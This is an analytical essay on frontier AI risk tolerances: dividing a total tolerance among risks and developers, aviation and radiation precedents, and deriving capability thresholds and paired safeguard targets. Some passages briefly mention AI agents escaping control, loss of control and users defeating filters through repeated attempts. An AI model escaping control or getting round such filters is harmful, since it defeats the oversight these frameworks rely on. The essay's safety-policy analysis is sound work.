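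Experts from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed borrowing risk limits from other industries with AI developers at a session that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held around the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to OECD.AI's account, participants doubted that AI could yet have anything like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, because frontier models keep changing and have so many uses that their risks are hard to foresee. They also warned against applying the same standard to dangers for which the evidence differs, such as cybercrime, which has a long record, and AI systems acting on their own, which is a much newer risk.

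The account also warns that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it. Koessler and colleagues identify three that anyone setting a tolerance has to make.

One question is how to weigh harms against benefits. Greater benefits can justify a laxer limit, but it is hard to say how much scientific progress makes up for how much disinformation. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit society should get for each expected death, and measured that benefit by aviation companies' revenue. This would not work well for AI, because revenue may not reflect much of the value of a scientific discovery.

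Another question is how much the cost of safeguards should count. A regulator can set a laxer limit where safeguards are expensive, or use the three zones and let cost affect only what a company must do in the middle one.

The last is how to deal with uncertainty. A strict limit will sometimes block a safe model, and a lax one will sometimes let a dangerous model through. Koessler and colleagues think the margin of safety should be larger for more serious and irreversible harms, so a limit for deaths needs a larger margin than one for injuries.

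### Whether to rely on a tolerance

The main argument for a risk tolerance is that it refers directly to the harm. A company that watches for a particular capability may choose a harmless one and miss the one that matters. A tolerance also gives different dangers a common unit, but this is a weaker argument because Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone could do that. But a tolerance also commits a company to acting on its estimates, and managers who set it in advance can't change it once they have seen the results.

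A risk tolerance also lets regulators avoid prescribing safeguards that may be out of date in a year. Companies can choose their own safeguards and have a reason to invent cheaper ones. But the regulator has to check the companies' risk estimates, which takes a lot of expertise and may require it to make its own estimates.

The strongest objection is that the estimates are unreliable. A tolerance makes this worse, because managers who can no longer adjust the limit have more reason to adjust the estimate. Another objection is that general-purpose AI resembles electricity, whose producers could not foresee all its uses and are not responsible for preventing every bad one. Koessler and colleagues accept this but conclude only that a tolerance must specify which effects it covers. They think the case for a tolerance is especially strong where one event could do large-scale harm and no downstream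 developer (a company that builds products on the model) could be held accountable instead.

People will also disagree about how much to value a human life, future generations or the environment. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. This seems to me their most persuasive argument, since a company that releases a model without stating a tolerance still accepts some level of risk.

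For both sets of reasons, they advise companies to derive capability thresholds from a risk tolerance and then rely mainly on the thresholds. A company would begin with risk models of a few key scenarios and use the tolerance to inform the thresholds without fixing them. If the risk estimates suggest that a threshold is too lax, the company may still keep it if the capability brings large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. The second exception is broad, because a company that wants to keep a threshold can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate. It should at least have to publish its reason.

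The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, reaches a similar ranking in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It agrees that a risk tolerance has the most direct link to harm. But it argues that aviation regulators can use one because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI may fail in ways nobody has seen before. The Forum therefore calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise" between risk tolerances and training compute thresholds, though it admits that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people will use a system.

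The Forum leaves open how companies might use different kinds of threshold together. Its important difference from Koessler and colleagues is that it does not ask companies to derive capability thresholds from a risk tolerance. A threshold without a stated tolerance still implies one, but nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows what that tolerance is. Ease of measurement is also a weaker argument than it was in February 2025, because Anthropic has since had trouble with its own capability levels.

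A group at the University of California, Berkeley, takes a broader view of what companies should limit. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, include discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption alongside weapons and cyber-attacks. They argue that a focus on sudden catastrophes neglects harms that build up slowly. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, and they lean towards caution in three ways:

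- A company should act when a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, by which they mean more than a detectable one, and not wait until the increase is severe.
- Some thresholds should ignore safeguards altogether, because users can get round almost all of them.
- For models whose weights anyone can download, a threshold might sit halfway to the ability of a human expert, since the developer can't withdraw such a model later.

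Raman and colleagues also describe two ways to compare a test result with a limit. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company will accept a model that raises novices' success at a dangerous task by up to 10 percentage points, and a trial finds an increase of 7 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 12. The model passes if the company compares the average with the limit, but fails if it compares the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger trial when the interval overlaps the limit. A company that estimates risk instead of capability must also choose between the average and the upper end.

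They propose no definitive probabilities, and they warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear cutoff. They would combine several criteria when no single measure is good enough, which is in effect an argument for a hybrid framework.

### What the experts agreed on

The largest survey on these questions, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), suggests that experts support risk tolerances more than they trust them. Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part. They worked in universities, government, business and civil society, and nearly a third lived in the United States. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and the figures below are average ratings.

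| Statement about risk tolerances | Average rating |
|---|---|
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between the two, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Tolerances should inform decisions to deploy a model | 1.22 |
| Tolerances should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
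| Exceeding a tolerance should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

Respondents supported every part of the three-zone scheme. They supported using a tolerance directly in deployment decisions more strongly than using it to set capability thresholds, which is the opposite of the priority Koessler and colleagues recommend. The wording may partly explain the difference, since Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the statement about setting capability thresholds may have been ambiguous. The score of zero for a strict rule is consistent with respondents' strong agreement that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that companies may play risks down (1.44).

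Survey respondents from the private sector were less supportive of basing capability thresholds on risk tolerances than other respondents, averaging −0.08 compared with 0.70. This may be partly because a company that derives its thresholds from a tolerance has to reveal how much risk it accepts, though the survey didn't test this.

Respondents also mildly agreed that tolerances should draw on those of other safety-critical industries (0.61), but agreed slightly more that those tolerances may not apply to AI (0.82).

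Only around 120 people answered the survey's questions about zones. The questionnaire never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may have suggested that they were. Schuett also co-wrote the paper with Koessler and Anderljung, and the survey's statements follow its categories closely. The results are better evidence of which version of a tolerance experts prefer than of whether they want one.

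### Who may set the number

Estimating a risk and deciding how much of it to accept require different kinds of authority. According to an OECD (2025) meeting summary, some experts pointed out that the level of risk can be assessed empirically, while how much risk to tolerate is a normative question. A structural engineer can estimate how likely a town's bridge is to collapse, but has no special authority to decide what chance of collapse the town should accept.

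AI developers know most about their models, but they gain from a lax tolerance while other people bear much of the harm. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, and that companies should set tolerances only if regulators do not. The survey respondents rejected leaving the decision to companies alone (−1.43), even as a temporary arrangement before governments take over (−1.03). They also mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

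A panel can include people whom a regulator might ignore, but it can also make it less clear who is responsible for the result. Ordinary members of the public may lack the technical knowledge to judge a model, as some respondents warned, and respondents valued input from the public (0.66) less than input from AI companies (1.12). That ordering is odd for setting a tolerance, which depends more on what risk people are willing to bear than on technical knowledge. US nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals in the 1980s. It would be sensible for a panel to advise, a regulator to decide and answer for the decision, and companies to show that their models stay within the limit. Raman and colleagues propose a similar division, in which regulators set acceptable levels of severity and developers make sure that models do not cross them.

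No government or regulator appears to have adopted a numerical risk tolerance for frontier AI by October 2026. At the Seoul summit, 27 nations and the EU announced that they would identify thresholds, and they meant to do so before the Paris summit, but the discussion in Paris left questions about measurement and coordination open. The EU Code lets providers set their own level of tolerable risk, and some US state laws define how severe a catastrophe must be but give no probability. The figures in Koessler and colleagues' paper are illustrations or come from other industries.

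In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still found no stable scientific consensus on managing these risks, and they list setting risk criteria among the steps with open problems. A company that builds a hybrid framework now has to choose its own figure for tolerable risk. It can make that choice easier to challenge by publishing the figure, the reasons for it, and the names of the people who approved it.

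## Dividing a total tolerance among risks, models and developers

When a company sets its own figure for tolerable risk, it limits only the danger from its own models, but the public is exposed to every company's models. Suppose each model may add at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a disaster. Ten models at that limit together add about 1 point, and fifty add nearly 5, even though every company has kept within its limit.

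*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem" and that Google DeepMind expects its framework to protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. But the companies' present limits cannot be added up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no provider that expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. xAI came closest, giving a severity for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it had no tolerance for loss of control.

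To limit the sum, somebody has to choose a total and divide it.

### A division among four risks and ten models

In an example with invented figures, society tolerates AI adding 1 percentage point to the annual chance of an event that causes at least EUR 1 billion in damage. It divides that point among the four risks that the EU Code specifies, then divides each risk's share equally among ten models.

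| Risk | Share of the total | All models, points a year | Each of ten models, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 40% | 0.4 | 0.04 (4 in 10,000) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | 30% | 0.3 | 0.03 (3 in 10,000) |
| Loss of control | 20% | 0.2 | 0.02 (2 in 10,000) |
| Harmful manipulation | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 (1 in 10,000) |
| Total | 100% | 1.0 | 0.10 (10 in 10,000) |

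A larger share of the tolerance means a looser limit. Cyber offence gets 40 per cent because society will accept more risk from it, perhaps because the same skills improve software, and not because it is the worst of the four dangers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a similar division inside one company. It lets the developer divide its tolerance among risks, so a developer that wants better coding abilities might allot more to cyber misuse. This is a sensible way to plan, but it lets product strategy influence which dangers the public has to bear. In the invented example, society fixes the shares and the developer has to fit its plans to them.

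Dividing a total risk tolerance more finely makes each limit stricter. Koessler and colleagues give an example from US rocket launches, where regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulators later replaced these limits, which added up to 90 in a million, with a single limit of 100 in a million. The total hardly changed, but the new rule no longer limited each hazard separately, so a launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and almost no other risk would have failed under the old rule and passed under the new one.

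Analysts need to divide the share again when they estimate a risk from only a few scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests working out how a modelled scenario relates to the wider category it represents, then converting the overall limit into a limit for that scenario. If a company models attacks that make up about half of the cyber risk, it should compare their combined probability with half of its cyber share, because the attacks it didn't model also use up part of that share.

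### Why the probabilities can be added

Adding probabilities is slightly wrong, but at this scale the error is tiny. If ten models each have a 0.0004 chance of contributing to a disaster in a year, and the disasters are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0004)¹⁰ = 0.003993

The simple sum is 0.004, which is slightly too high because it counts years with two or more disasters more than once. Adding the four risks gives 1 point, when the exact figure is about 0.997. The error becomes large only when the probabilities are large. If ten independent events each have a 20 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 89 per cent, but the sum is 200 per cent.

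The chance that at least one event happens can't exceed the sum of the events' separate chances, even if the events aren't independent. This rule is called the union bound. The sum is a limit on the total risk only if every event is counted under at least one model, and events can easily be missed when an attacker uses two models.

Suppose a criminal group needs one company's model to find a weakness in a bank's software and another company's to exploit it, and the chance of such an attack is 2 in 10,000 a year. Removing either model would prevent the attack, so both companies should count the full risk. Their figures then add up to 4 in 10,000, twice the true risk. This double counting wastes some of the tolerance but doesn't endanger anyone.

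If either model could have done the whole job, the reported total is too low instead. Each company can truthfully claim that the group would have used its rival's model, so both report an added risk of zero. Yet with neither model available, the risk would have been 2 in 10,000 lower. When companies measure added risk against what rivals already offer, the total can grow without appearing in any company's figures. To avoid this, every company in the example should compare its model with a world that has none of the ten.

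Companies may also miss an attack that uses several companies' models if each tests only its own model and stops when that model can't complete the attack alone. To find the danger, testers would have to combine the model with rivals' public models.

### When an eleventh model arrives

An eleventh model with the same allowance brings the cyber total to 0.44 points, 10% over the limit, even though it is no more dangerous than the other ten. A regulator could reject the new model, which protects the companies that came first, or cut every model's allowance to about 0.036 points. The ten existing developers would then need better safeguards for models they had already released, and a developer that had let anyone download its weights could do very little to add them.

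The regulator also has to decide what counts as a model. If each release gets its own allowance, a company can double its share by selling one system under two names. It is better to give each developer one allowance that covers all its models still in use, including older ones. A model that people can still download uses up part of the tolerance even after its developer has stopped selling it.

### Rules for sharing it out

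A total tolerance can be divided by rules other than equal shares. Climate negotiators have argued over similar rules for dividing carbon emissions, and an unsigned web page, *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, applies several of them to AI. The table compares six rules.

| Rule | Fairness | Incentives | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Treats developers alike, however useful their models are | Rewards splitting a company or a model in two | Easy once there is a definition of a developer |
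| By benefit | Favours models that help the most people | Invites inflated claims of benefit | Hard, because benefits have no agreed measure |
| By cost of reducing risk | Asks most of those who can do it cheaply | Punishes a company for getting better at safety | Hard, because only the companies know their costs |
| By past position | Favours established companies | Rewards whoever took most risk before the cut-off date | Politically easy, but needs estimates of past risk |
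| Reserve for newcomers | Keeps the market open at the expense of existing developers | Encourages entry, including by weak developers | Easy, apart from guessing how many will come |
| Tradable shares | Depends on who receives the shares at the start | Gives every developer a reason to cut its risk | Needs risk estimates good enough to sell |

Dividing the tolerance according to developers' past positions appeals to negotiators because nobody has to give anything up at first. If AI followed the approach used for carbon, a company that runs 20 per cent of the computing power would get 20 per cent of the tolerance. A compromise from climate policy starts with present shares and moves towards equal shares over some years. This would be hard to apply to AI because the leading companies may change before the transition ends.

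Trading has the strongest theoretical case. Suppose two developers are each allowed 0.04 points of cyber risk. The first is at 0.04 and can get down to 0.02 for EUR 10 million, while the second is at 0.06 and would have to spend EUR 200 million to get down to 0.04. If the first makes its cut and sells the 0.02 points of allowance it no longer needs to the second for EUR 50 million, the first gains EUR 40 million and the second saves EUR 150 million. Their combined risk is 0.08 points, the same total that equal shares allow.

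But this works only if the seller's estimate is right. If its true risk is still 0.04, the trade has raised the total by 0.02 points with formal approval. Errors are likely to run in this direction, because developers whose risk is underestimated will appear to have the most to sell. Carbon traders can measure emissions or calculate them from fuel use, but no comparable instrument exists for measuring the chance of a cyber-attack.

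For now, equal shares with a reserve seem the most workable. If the regulator in the example had held back a fifth of the cyber tolerance, each of the ten developers would have started with 0.032 points instead of 0.04, and two newcomers could have received the same share. Equal shares don't reflect differences in benefit and cost, but nobody has to measure those differences.

### The aviation precedent

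Aircraft designers have worked with a divided tolerance for decades. The guidance that US and European regulators give them starts from past accidents. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to be no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions, meaning failures or combinations of failures, that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

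- All serious accidents: 10⁻⁶ per flight-hour.
- Those caused by aircraft systems: 10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷.
- Each of 100 failure conditions: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 100 conditions was assumed for convenience, not counted. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, all at the limit, its total would be three times the target. It would meet the target only if enough of those conditions were well below their limits.

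The division also takes place within a single aircraft type. Nobody divides an allowed number of accidents among Airbus, Boeing and the airlines, and the limit per flight-hour doesn't limit accidents per year. At one system-caused accident per 10 million flight-hours, 50 million hours of flying a year would lead to five expected accidents, and twice as much flying would lead to ten. People accept this partly because more flying brings more benefit. Similarly, an AI risk limit per conversation or per user wouldn't limit the total risk per year.

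Regulators also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable the designer believes that failure to be. Ziosi and colleagues cite a similar goal, that no single failure may cause loss of life, as an example of how safety engineers set objectives.

Nobody can verify that a single component fails only once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. But if two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, and engineers can check each part's failure rate by running 100 copies of it for a few months. This works only if the parts are independent. Two pumps that draw on the same contaminated fuel, for example, can fail together.

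An AI developer could adopt this requirement without knowing any probabilities. A model would not pass if the failure of one filter were enough to let it help cause a disaster, even if its estimated cyber risk were below 0.04 points. A filter and the model's training to refuse dangerous requests would count as two barriers only if testers had tried and failed to find a trick that defeats both. The requirement protects against badly wrong estimates, the main weakness of the numerical shares.

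### The radiation precedent

Radiation protection is a closer parallel to the problem of several developers, because one person may receive doses from several unconnected operators. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends a limit for members of the public of 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together, excluding natural background radiation and medical treatment. The millisievert is a unit of dose weighted for biological harm. Regulators can add doses together because they assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose.

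Regulators pair the limit on total radiation dose with a lower figure for each source, called a source constraint or dose constraint, because the total alone doesn't determine how much one operator may release. In Britain the figure is 0.3 millisieverts a year for a new source and 0.5 for a whole site. With a constraint for each source, regulators can judge one operator's plans without knowing what the others will do.

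Three sources at 0.3 millisieverts each give a person 0.9, which is within the limit of 1, but a fourth brings the dose to 1.2. Two sites at 0.5 reach the limit exactly. The constraints therefore keep people within the limit only because few live close to several large sources. Operators must also keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, so most people's doses should be well below these figures.

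Geography does not limit exposure to AI in this way. Anybody with a computer in a hospital or a power station is within reach of every model on the internet, so a fixed allowance per developer stops protecting people as the number of developers grows. AI regulators could still copy the approach of setting a total limit for the public and a lower limit for each source, but they would have to keep checking the total risk without any equivalent of dose meters, and lower the allowances when it got too high.

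### Judging one model's overall risk

Adding up the rows in the example gives the kind of overall judgement that the EU Code requires, but this is easy only because each row is a probability of the same kind of event. Most real assessments don't express risks in this common form. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks usually judge each risk separately and either don't combine the risks or don't explain how they do. They also found that little research has tested whether traditional ways of combining risks work for AI.

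One difficulty is that harms come in different units. A biological attack kills people, a cyber-attack may mainly cost money, and a manipulated election may do neither. A damage limit of EUR 1 billion could miss the election. Counting an event if it passes either a death threshold or a financial one avoids converting deaths into euros, but the choice of thresholds still implies an exchange rate. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. That implies $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. xAI's threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion implies $10 million per death. Probably nobody meant either figure as a price, but anyone who adds up events using one of these definitions is applying its exchange rate.

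Annual totals are also hard to combine with thresholds for single events. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks of each type in a year by their chance of success and the average damage, subtract the damage that would have occurred without AI, and add the results. They warn that this sum is an annual total, while the $1 billion threshold in California's law applies to a single incident. A thousand attacks that cost $1 million each would total $1 billion in a year, but none would be catastrophic under the law, and the invented tolerance would not cover them either.

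A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine unlike harms. The assessor scores each risk, multiplies the score by a weight for the risk's importance and adds the results. This always produces an answer, but the weights are value judgements, and a reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether a good score for privacy has offset a worrying one for biology.

Risks can also be linked. A model that is good at deceiving people is also good at tricking employees into giving up their passwords, and a thief who steals the weights can use them for both cyber and biological attacks. If separate teams estimate the four risks and each assumes that nothing else has gone wrong, they will leave out the cases where one failure leads to another.

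Even correct estimates can be misleading when the risks share a cause. If the ten cyber risks in the example are independent, the chance of two or more disasters in the same year is about 7 in a million. If they all depend on one flaw shared by every model, the chance of any disaster falls from 40 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, but all ten then happen together. Under a tolerance based only on the chance of at least one disaster, the second situation would count as ten times safer. Regulators who worry about the worst years need a separate limit for several disasters at once, or a stricter limit for much larger damage.

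Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The argument for allowing compensation comes from the established risk management principle "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if it is offset by equal or greater reductions elsewhere. Suppose a model exceeds its cyber share by 0.02 points but is 0.02 points below its CBRN share. The total chance of a disaster is the same as if it had met both shares exactly, so a ban would seem overly strict.

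The case against offsetting one risk with another is stronger while the estimates are poor. A company allowed to do this has a reason to claim reductions in whichever estimate is hardest to check, and people at risk from a cyber-attack gain little from a lower chance of an epidemic somewhere else. A model should therefore have to stay within its share for every risk. Because the shares here add up exactly to the total, a model that does so also stays within the total. A separate check of the total is useful only if a regulator allows some flexibility, for instance by letting a model exceed one share by a quarter as long as its overall figure stays within 0.10 points. The example has no such allowance, so each model's cyber figure has to stay within 0.04 points.

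### Who could run a shared budget

A voluntary division among competitors would be fragile. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, while under a common rule they would take 69 months with a 4.1 per cent chance. If one company adopts the common rule alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts. The mechanism is plausible without these figures, because a company that leaves some of its allowance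 unused can't stop a rival from using it.

In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. It also doesn't set a total risk tolerance for the companies to share, which audits could check.

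The most direct numerical proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, which, as Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, proposes a maximum existential risk per company per month, with 1 per cent as an example. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, and a government would have to enforce the cap. A company at the cap for a year would pose a risk of about 11 per cent, and three such companies would together pose about 30 per cent. Total risk would therefore grow with the number of companies, just as it grows with the number of models under a limit per model. To keep the combined risk of three companies at the level allowed for one, the government would have to divide the 1 per cent among them.

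The carbon page proposes a true shared budget. Somebody sets a total for AI and divides it among sectors such as health and finance, and each sector divides its share among organisations and then among their systems. This would need a regulator with authority over every sector, standard tests, outside auditors and penalties for false reports. The page has no named author and gives no worked example for frontier models. *CENTRY* (2026) formalises the last step of this division, with separate budgets for a system's data, hardware and models, but an organisation could apply that method alone, without restraining any other organisation.

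Other proposals avoid the problem of measuring risk by limiting computing power. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes that a regulator cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, so that those with strong safeguards needed fewer permits for the same run. The scheme would also need random audits and penalties high enough to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Cloud companies already meter compute, so the scheme would be much easier to police than a trade in probabilities. But Christoph concedes that compute isn't a direct measure of harm, and if developers learn to train more dangerous models with the same compute, the risk can rise under a constant cap. The European carbon market also issued too many permits at first, and prices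 crashed before regulators tightened it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes allowances for the compute used to run models for consumers, but it aims at efficiency and would do little to limit catastrophic risk.

*Taking control* (2023) proposes limiting the number of dangerous models directly. It would ban development above a certain level of compute worldwide, except inside an international body called MAGIC. National regulators certified by MAGIC would oversee a band below that level. Total risk is easier to control when it has few contributors. This proposal needs the most ambitious institution of all, because a country that stayed outside could undo the ban.

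A 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs proposes sharing the losses among developers instead. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible company could pay, the other frontier companies would be jointly liable for the rest, much as US insurers cover the debts of a failed insurer through state guaranty associations. This would require legislation and a body to collect the money, but nobody would have to estimate probabilities in advance. Companies would have a reason to worry about careless rivals, although the scheme wouldn't cap the risk, and money can't compensate for the worst outcomes.

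Anterola and colleagues make the more modest proposal of a common minimum threshold, measured the same way by every company. Companies could set stricter thresholds but not looser ones. An oversight body would have to compel audits and punish unsupported claims, and they find that no existing instrument does this across companies. California's law, for instance, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared standard. A common minimum doesn't limit total risk, since any number of models could sit just below the threshold. But regulators can't add up risks that every company measures differently, so they would need a shared way of measuring before they could set a shared risk budget.

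Until such a body exists, a company can divide a total by itself. It can state how much risk it thinks society should accept from all frontier AI, count the comparable models in use, and hold itself to an equal share. In the example, a company that expected twenty such models instead of ten would allow itself 0.02 points for cyber offence. If it publishes the total and the count, critics can dispute either, and the company has to lower its share when the count rises.

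## Turning a tolerance into capability thresholds and required safeguards

A developer with a share of 0.04 points for cyber offence knows how much risk its model may add, but tests can't measure that risk directly. Testers can count the hacking tasks the model completes and measure how often a filter stops dangerous requests, and the developer then has to work out which results would keep the risk within its share. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared company frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the frameworks often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is or what a test result implies about the severity and likelihood of harm.

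### Pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator

Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, which researches AI risk management, describe a way to turn a risk tolerance into capability thresholds and required safeguards in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They borrow much of it from nuclear power and aviation.

1. Set a tolerance. If the size of the harm is hard to express as a number, the developer may describe a scenario and attach a probability to it, such as a 10 per cent yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
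2. Build a risk model that breaks each route to harm into steps whose probability or size experts can estimate.
3. Choose a key risk indicator, which is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, and a key control indicator, which is a measurable stand-in for the strength of safeguards.
4. Use the risk model to pair them. If the risk indicator reaches a certain value, the control indicator must reach at least a corresponding value, or the risk will exceed the tolerance.
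5. Keep measuring both during training and after release. If the safeguards can't reach the required value, put development on hold until they can.

The most important risk indicator is the model's ability at dangerous tasks, so the threshold set on it is a capability threshold. The control indicator is a bigger change from ordinary if-then commitments. A developer can meet those with a weak filter, but the control indicator sets a measured target that a weak filter would miss.

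Campos and colleagues want control indicators for three kinds of safeguard. Containment indicators measure how hard it is for someone to steal the model or for an AI agent to escape control. Deployment indicators measure how easily users can bypass the model's restrictions, for instance by counting the conversations per month in which somebody succeeds. Assurance indicators concern the evidence that a model able to cause harm on its own won't do so. As of early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models, so a developer whose risk model requires one would have to stop.

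They illustrate a pair with fictional figures. If a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of computer security puzzles, the developer must protect the weights to level 3 on the research organisation RAND's security scale, to keep the yearly risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent. The example is incomplete because protecting the weights from theft does not stop a criminal from paying for an account, so the pair would also need a deployment indicator.

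The tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold depend on each other, so fixing any two determines the third. Developers have few effective safeguards against the worst risks, and Campos and colleagues expect that in practice safeguards will be fixed and developers will have to limit capability. They also want developers to do most of the derivation before the final training run, partly because strong security takes a long time to build.

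### The pairs for the cyber-attack example

An invented example shows how the derivation works. Suppose 20 capable groups each attempt a major cyber-attack once a year. Without AI, each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing EUR 1 billion in damage. The developer's model multiplies that chance by u, and its safeguards remove a share e of the increase. The calculation runs as follows:

- Yearly risk without AI: 20 × 1/10,000 = 0.002.
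- Yearly risk with the model and no safeguards: 0.002 × u.
- Risk the model adds: 0.002 × (u − 1).
- Risk the model adds with safeguards: 0.002 × (u − 1) × (1 − e).

The last figure must not exceed the developer's share, which is 0.0004. Dividing both sides by 0.002 gives a simpler rule:

(u − 1) × (1 − e) ≤ 0.2

Any pair of values that satisfies this rule keeps the developer within its share. The table gives three.

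| Safeguards remove (e) | Highest permitted u | Added risk without safeguards | Added risk with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 98% | 11 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

A model that raises attackers' chances of success by a fifth needs no safeguards. One that triples them needs safeguards that remove 90 per cent of the increase. Safeguards that remove 98 per cent let through a fifth as much, so they are enough for an increase five times as large. At u = 21, the safeguards would have to remove 99 per cent.

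The rule can also be used to calculate the risk a model adds with given safeguards. A developer that released a model with u = 11 behind 90 per cent safeguards, for example, would add a risk of 0.002, five times its share.

No single test measures e. Suppose a filter stops 98 of every 100 dangerous requests at random, and one success gives an attacker all the help they need. An attacker who tries 50 times has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, of getting through. The filter's e is then about 36 per cent, which permits a u of only 1.3. A useful control indicator would measure how often determined people get through after many attempts, with the company's account bans in force.

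Theft matters just as much, because thieves can run the model without its filters. If the safeguards remove 98 per cent of the increase but there is a 5 per cent chance that an attacking group has stolen the weights, the share of the increase that remains is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9 per cent. The highest permitted u falls from 11 to about 3.9. At high capability levels, better filters therefore help little until the weights are secure.

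### Tiers defined by expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines its tiers by expected harm, rather than by capability as the EU Code does, and fixes the response to each tier in advance. The memo came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

Caputo and colleagues would base risk tiers on the probability and severity of harm wherever analysts can estimate both. Where the margins of error would be unacceptably large, they would use scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions of it as lower ones. They would define tiers by capability only where scenarios also fail. They consider cyber-attacks one of the best candidates for numerical estimates because the field already has risk management methods and incident reports, and because they expect AI to cause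 minor attacks on weak systems before it causes major ones.

In the example, with invented boundaries, an added risk of up to 0.0004 might be "acceptable", up to 0.004 "risky", up to 0.02 "dangerous" and anything higher "unacceptable". A model with u = 3 would start at the top of the risky tier, and safeguards that removed 90 per cent of the increase would bring it down to acceptable. The arithmetic is the same as for the pairs, but the tiers also show the risk before safeguards, and so how much depends on the safeguards working. Caputo and colleagues conclude that if attackers can remove or circumvent the safeguards, a very capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever safeguards its developer adds.

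Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to decide which safeguards a tier requires. In the first, the developer has a risk budget and may choose any combination of safeguards that brings the risk down far enough. For example, suppose a technique costs $500,000 and makes dangerous help 10 per cent harder to obtain. A developer that needed to remove 90 per cent of the increase in risk would need 22 such techniques, costing $11 million, even if each worked independently of the others. In the second, a regulator prescribes safeguards for each tier regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues think this may be preferable while the science of safeguards is young, or if the regulator doesn't trust companies to weigh cost against risk. They suggest that protecting model weights, for example, may be worth requiring whatever it costs.

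Campos and colleagues' control thresholds are closer to the risk budget, because a developer first determines how much protection it needs and then decides how to provide it. For the cyber example, a mixture seems best. A regulator could require any developer whose model reaches u = 3 to strongly protect the weights, and let the developer choose its filters and account checks.

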